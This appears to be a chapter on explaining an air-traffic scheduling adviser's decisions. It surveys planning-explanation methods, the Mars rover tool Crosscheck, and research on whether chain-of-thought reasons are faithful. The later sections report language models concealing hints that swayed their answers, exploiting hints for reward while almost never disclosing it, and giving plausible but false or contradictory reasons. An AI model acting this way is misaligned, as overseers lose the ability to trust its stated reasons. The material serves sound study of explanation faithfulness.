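Much of the research on such explanations comes from automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, propose a method that follows the plan to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserts the user's action and plans again from there. It returns the new plan with its cost, or reports that it found none. The adviser could fix Flight 12 in second place, find the best order for the others and report that this would raise the total delay from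 11 minutes to 14.

The planner may undo the user's action. If the controller suggests turning Flight 12 towards the runway now, the best-scoring continuation might be to turn it away again and land it fourth. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the state where the user stepped in. It could still rejoin its original plan a few steps later, and the explanation would then be how much worse the detour makes the plan's score.

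The user may also care about a different measure. If the adviser minimises delay and the controller cares about fuel, a separate checking program can calculate how much fuel each order would use. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, a 2021 paper, generalises the method by turning the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem.

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) say in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* that a good answer shows that the user's alternative either prevents a valid plan or is no better than the original. They note that the user's suggestion sometimes improves the plan. That could easily happen with the adviser on a busy evening, when it has time to examine only some of the possible orders.

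These comparisons rely on repeatability. Fox and colleagues say one advantage of planning is that most planners make each choice in a deterministic, repeatable way. If the adviser's total delay varied by three minutes between runs on the same input, the controller could learn nothing about Flight 12 from a three-minute difference.

### When the user and the planner disagree about the facts

Sometimes a controller expects a different order because of a mistaken belief about the situation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a way to correct such beliefs. Their method takes in the plan, the planner's description of the problem and the user's description. It returns the smallest correction to the user's description that makes the plan the best available, so that

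C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

where π is the plan, M′ is the user's corrected description, C is the cost of the plan under that description and C* is the lowest cost of any plan under it.

In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may fall over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. The explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The robot also has to crouch, but the explanation leaves this out because tucking the arm makes it crouch automatically.

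The adviser's correction might be that a new rule requires six miles behind a heavy aircraft instead of four. The controller and the adviser might disagree about twenty other things, but the controller needs to hear only about those that affect Flight 12.

The method needs a formal description of what the user believes, which the software would have to learn or guess. It also assumes that the user can work out the best plan from the corrected description, which is hard with nine aircraft. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several corrections can tie for smallest, and users find some more valuable than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

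A more serious problem is that the planner may be wrong. In the faulty note example, the controller correctly believes that wind clears the turbulence, and the smallest correction would teach the controller the adviser's mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues let the user dispute a correction and have the planner's description changed instead. Users are more likely to do this if the explanation states the rule than if it only reports a cost.

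### Explaining a schedule on Mars

The Perseverance team has used contrastive explanation in its daily work. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains why the scheduler left out an activity planners wanted. It takes in the activities, the constraints on each one, and limits on the whole plan, such as a minimum battery charge. It shows the schedule, the step at which the activity became impossible, and the constraints planners would have to relax.

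The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards, because revising its choices would take too long on the rover's slow computer. An activity can therefore fail to fit because of one placed much earlier. Crosscheck finds the placement responsible by repeated halving. It reruns the scheduler with only the first half of the higher-priority activities, checks whether the missing activity now fits, and halves the range again. With 64 activities, this takes about six runs.

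Crosscheck then looks for the constraints that clash at that step. It checks each one alone, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a group that leaves no time for the activity. Suppose a one-hour activity has three constraints:

- The light is suitable at 10:00 and 11:00.
- The arm is free at 11:00 and 12:00.
- The radio schedule allows 10:00 and 12:00.

Each pair of constraints leaves one possible hour, but all three together leave none, so checking only single constraints and pairs would miss the conflict. Crosscheck covers seven types of constraint at this stage, so it has at most 127 groups to check. In realistic plans, the largest group that clashed had three members.

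Fixing the first clash may reveal that a later activity also blocks the missing one, so planners have to change the plan and look again. Battery failures are harder to attribute, because many activities together drain the battery. Crosscheck lists them by the energy they used. In one published example, warming up the rover's wheels and arm accounted for over 90% of the energy listed.

In weekly trials, planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes alone what to change, although some of its scheduling terms were unfamiliar. Crosscheck can be this specific because the scheduler works from a written list of constraints, whereas an adviser built on a language model has no such list to search.

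### Whether a model's stated reasons are true

A language model can give reasons on request, and many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Such an account is faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest some tests of faithfulness. If an engineer can reverse a step's meaning without changing the answer, the step was irrelevant. The account should also disclose every important cause.

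In an early study from 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts with multiple-choice example questions whose right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on new questions even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested newer models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the formatting. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and mentioned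 doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the main test in March 2026 on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly linked to model size. Models mentioned hints from an unauthorised source 79% of the time, but mentioned hints claiming that they had chosen the same answer before only 36% of the time.

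The overall rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was looser. Judging the same 10,276 answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Chance may also have lowered some of the rates. Young ran each question once without the hint and once with it, so an answer that changed by chance could be mistaken for one changed by the hint. Reordering the options alone moved models to the target answer in about 3% of runs, while the claim about an earlier answer moved them in only about 11%. Up to about a quarter of the changes seen with that claim might therefore have had nothing to do with it, in which case the model had no influence to mention.

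In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The adviser's makers should therefore save the private reasoning for the engineer to check, along with the short explanation shown on the controller's screen.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

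Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a stated reason can be true but incomplete. They gave small models the same hinted question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it, so the reasoning isn't always made up afterwards.

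The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a controller sees only one explanation. If every attempt has the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance per attempt is enough to reach 89% over 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting.

There is better evidence that explanations contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models tried to predict how another model would answer related questions. When they saw that model's explanations, they corrected 11% to 36.5% of their wrong predictions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. An adviser that has to work through nine aircraft step by step may therefore give more reliable reasons than one that recognises a familiar pattern at once.

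False reasons also appear without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two opposite questions, which is contradictory, and justify it differently each time. Engineers could test the adviser for this by asking whether Flight 12 should land before Flight 30 and, separately, whether Flight 30 should land before Flight 12. If it answers yes to both, it can't be applying one consistent rule, whatever reasons it gives.

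Plausible reasoning can hide a failure to follow instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a supplied source. On one set of sources, a Claude model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction could not have spotted the problem. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three leading models tested, at 81.3%.

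### The same category for different reasons

Explanations can vary even when the answer doesn't. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, March 2026) tested an assistant that helps people apply European drone rules. The assistant looks up relevant passages, classifies a planned flight by criteria such as its level of ground risk, and gives its reasons. The researchers ran it ten times on each of five planned flights.

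| Output | Consistency of the category | Similarity of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 59.3% |
| Ground risk | 86.7% | 43.9% |
| Air risk | 96.7% | 60.2% |
| Depth of assessment | 100% | 66.9% |
| Overall | 91.7% | 57.6% |

The gap doesn't prove that the reasons changed. The similarity score compares wording, so "few people live below" and "the area is sparsely populated" would count as different. A better test would list the facts each explanation relies on and compare the lists. If one run puts a drone in the low-risk category because the area is sparsely populated and another does so because the drone is light, the two explanations imply different risk categories for a heavy drone over the same area.

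Majority votes over the ten runs were right 81.8% of the time, so the assistant was more consistent than accurate. These figures are rough, and some don't fit the stated design. For example, with five operations, the accuracy for each output should be a multiple of 20%, but the paper reports 66.6% for the regulatory pathway.

The assistant's design is still sensible. It saves the full text the model received so that an engineer can replay the answer. When the model's private reasoning is available, the assistant stores it separately for debugging and never uses it as evidence for a claim about the rules.

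### A reason that a replay can refute

These results support a serious objection to demanding reasons from a model. A model that must give a reason for every change will always produce one, and people may trust fluent reasons more than they should. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 37 recent papers on autonomous systems relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked.

An explanation is usually expected to make a prediction that a replay could prove wrong. Suppose the adviser says that Flight 12 dropped from second place to fourth because of a stronger crosswind. If the engineer restores the earlier wind and changes nothing else, Flight 12 should return to second place. If it stays fourth, the explanation is probably false. A reason such as "to improve the overall flow" makes no specific prediction, so the makers should reject it.

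Karvonen and colleagues' results support judging explanations this way, whatever their source. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Given the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself. When they trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, some explanations made confident, specific predictions that were wrong.

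But replay can make a true explanation look false when either of two causes would have changed the answer on its own. If the wind and the new release would each have moved Flight 12 to fourth, restoring only the original wind leaves it there, even though the wind was a real cause. Testing combinations solves this only if the engineer thinks to include the other cause.

Some parts of the input also can't be changed without changing something else. To test whether the heavy aircraft ahead caused the drop, an engineer could delete it, but that also shortens the input and moves every later aircraft up one place. Replacing it with a lighter aircraft may change the speed as well as the turbulence.

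Unstable answers are another difficulty. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of faithfulness for treating a single run as decisive when both answers and explanations vary. Karvonen and colleagues left out behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. The adviser's near-ties are of this kind, and its stated reasons may be least reliable in those cases. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) reported that the final step of a model's reasoning tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80.

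In other cases, no single edit to the input would isolate the cause. For example, an engineer might suspect that the adviser behaves differently because it has recognised a test without saying so. The engineer could instead try tools that read a model's internal activity, but when Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them on cases where they could check the answer, none improved predictions of how the model would behave.

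A successful prediction doesn't show that the whole explanation is true. "Flight 12 needs more space because of turbulence" and "the model reacts to the word 'heavy'" both predict that Flight 12 will move up if a light aircraft replaces the heavy one. The engineer can test between them by replacing the word "heavy" with the aircraft's type, but a third explanation may fit both results.

Most of this testing has to wait until after the shift, but the adviser could do a little of it before showing a reason. It could restore the one fact named in its explanation, rerun the decision and check whether the old order returns. If the old order doesn't return, the screen should show that the cause is unknown.
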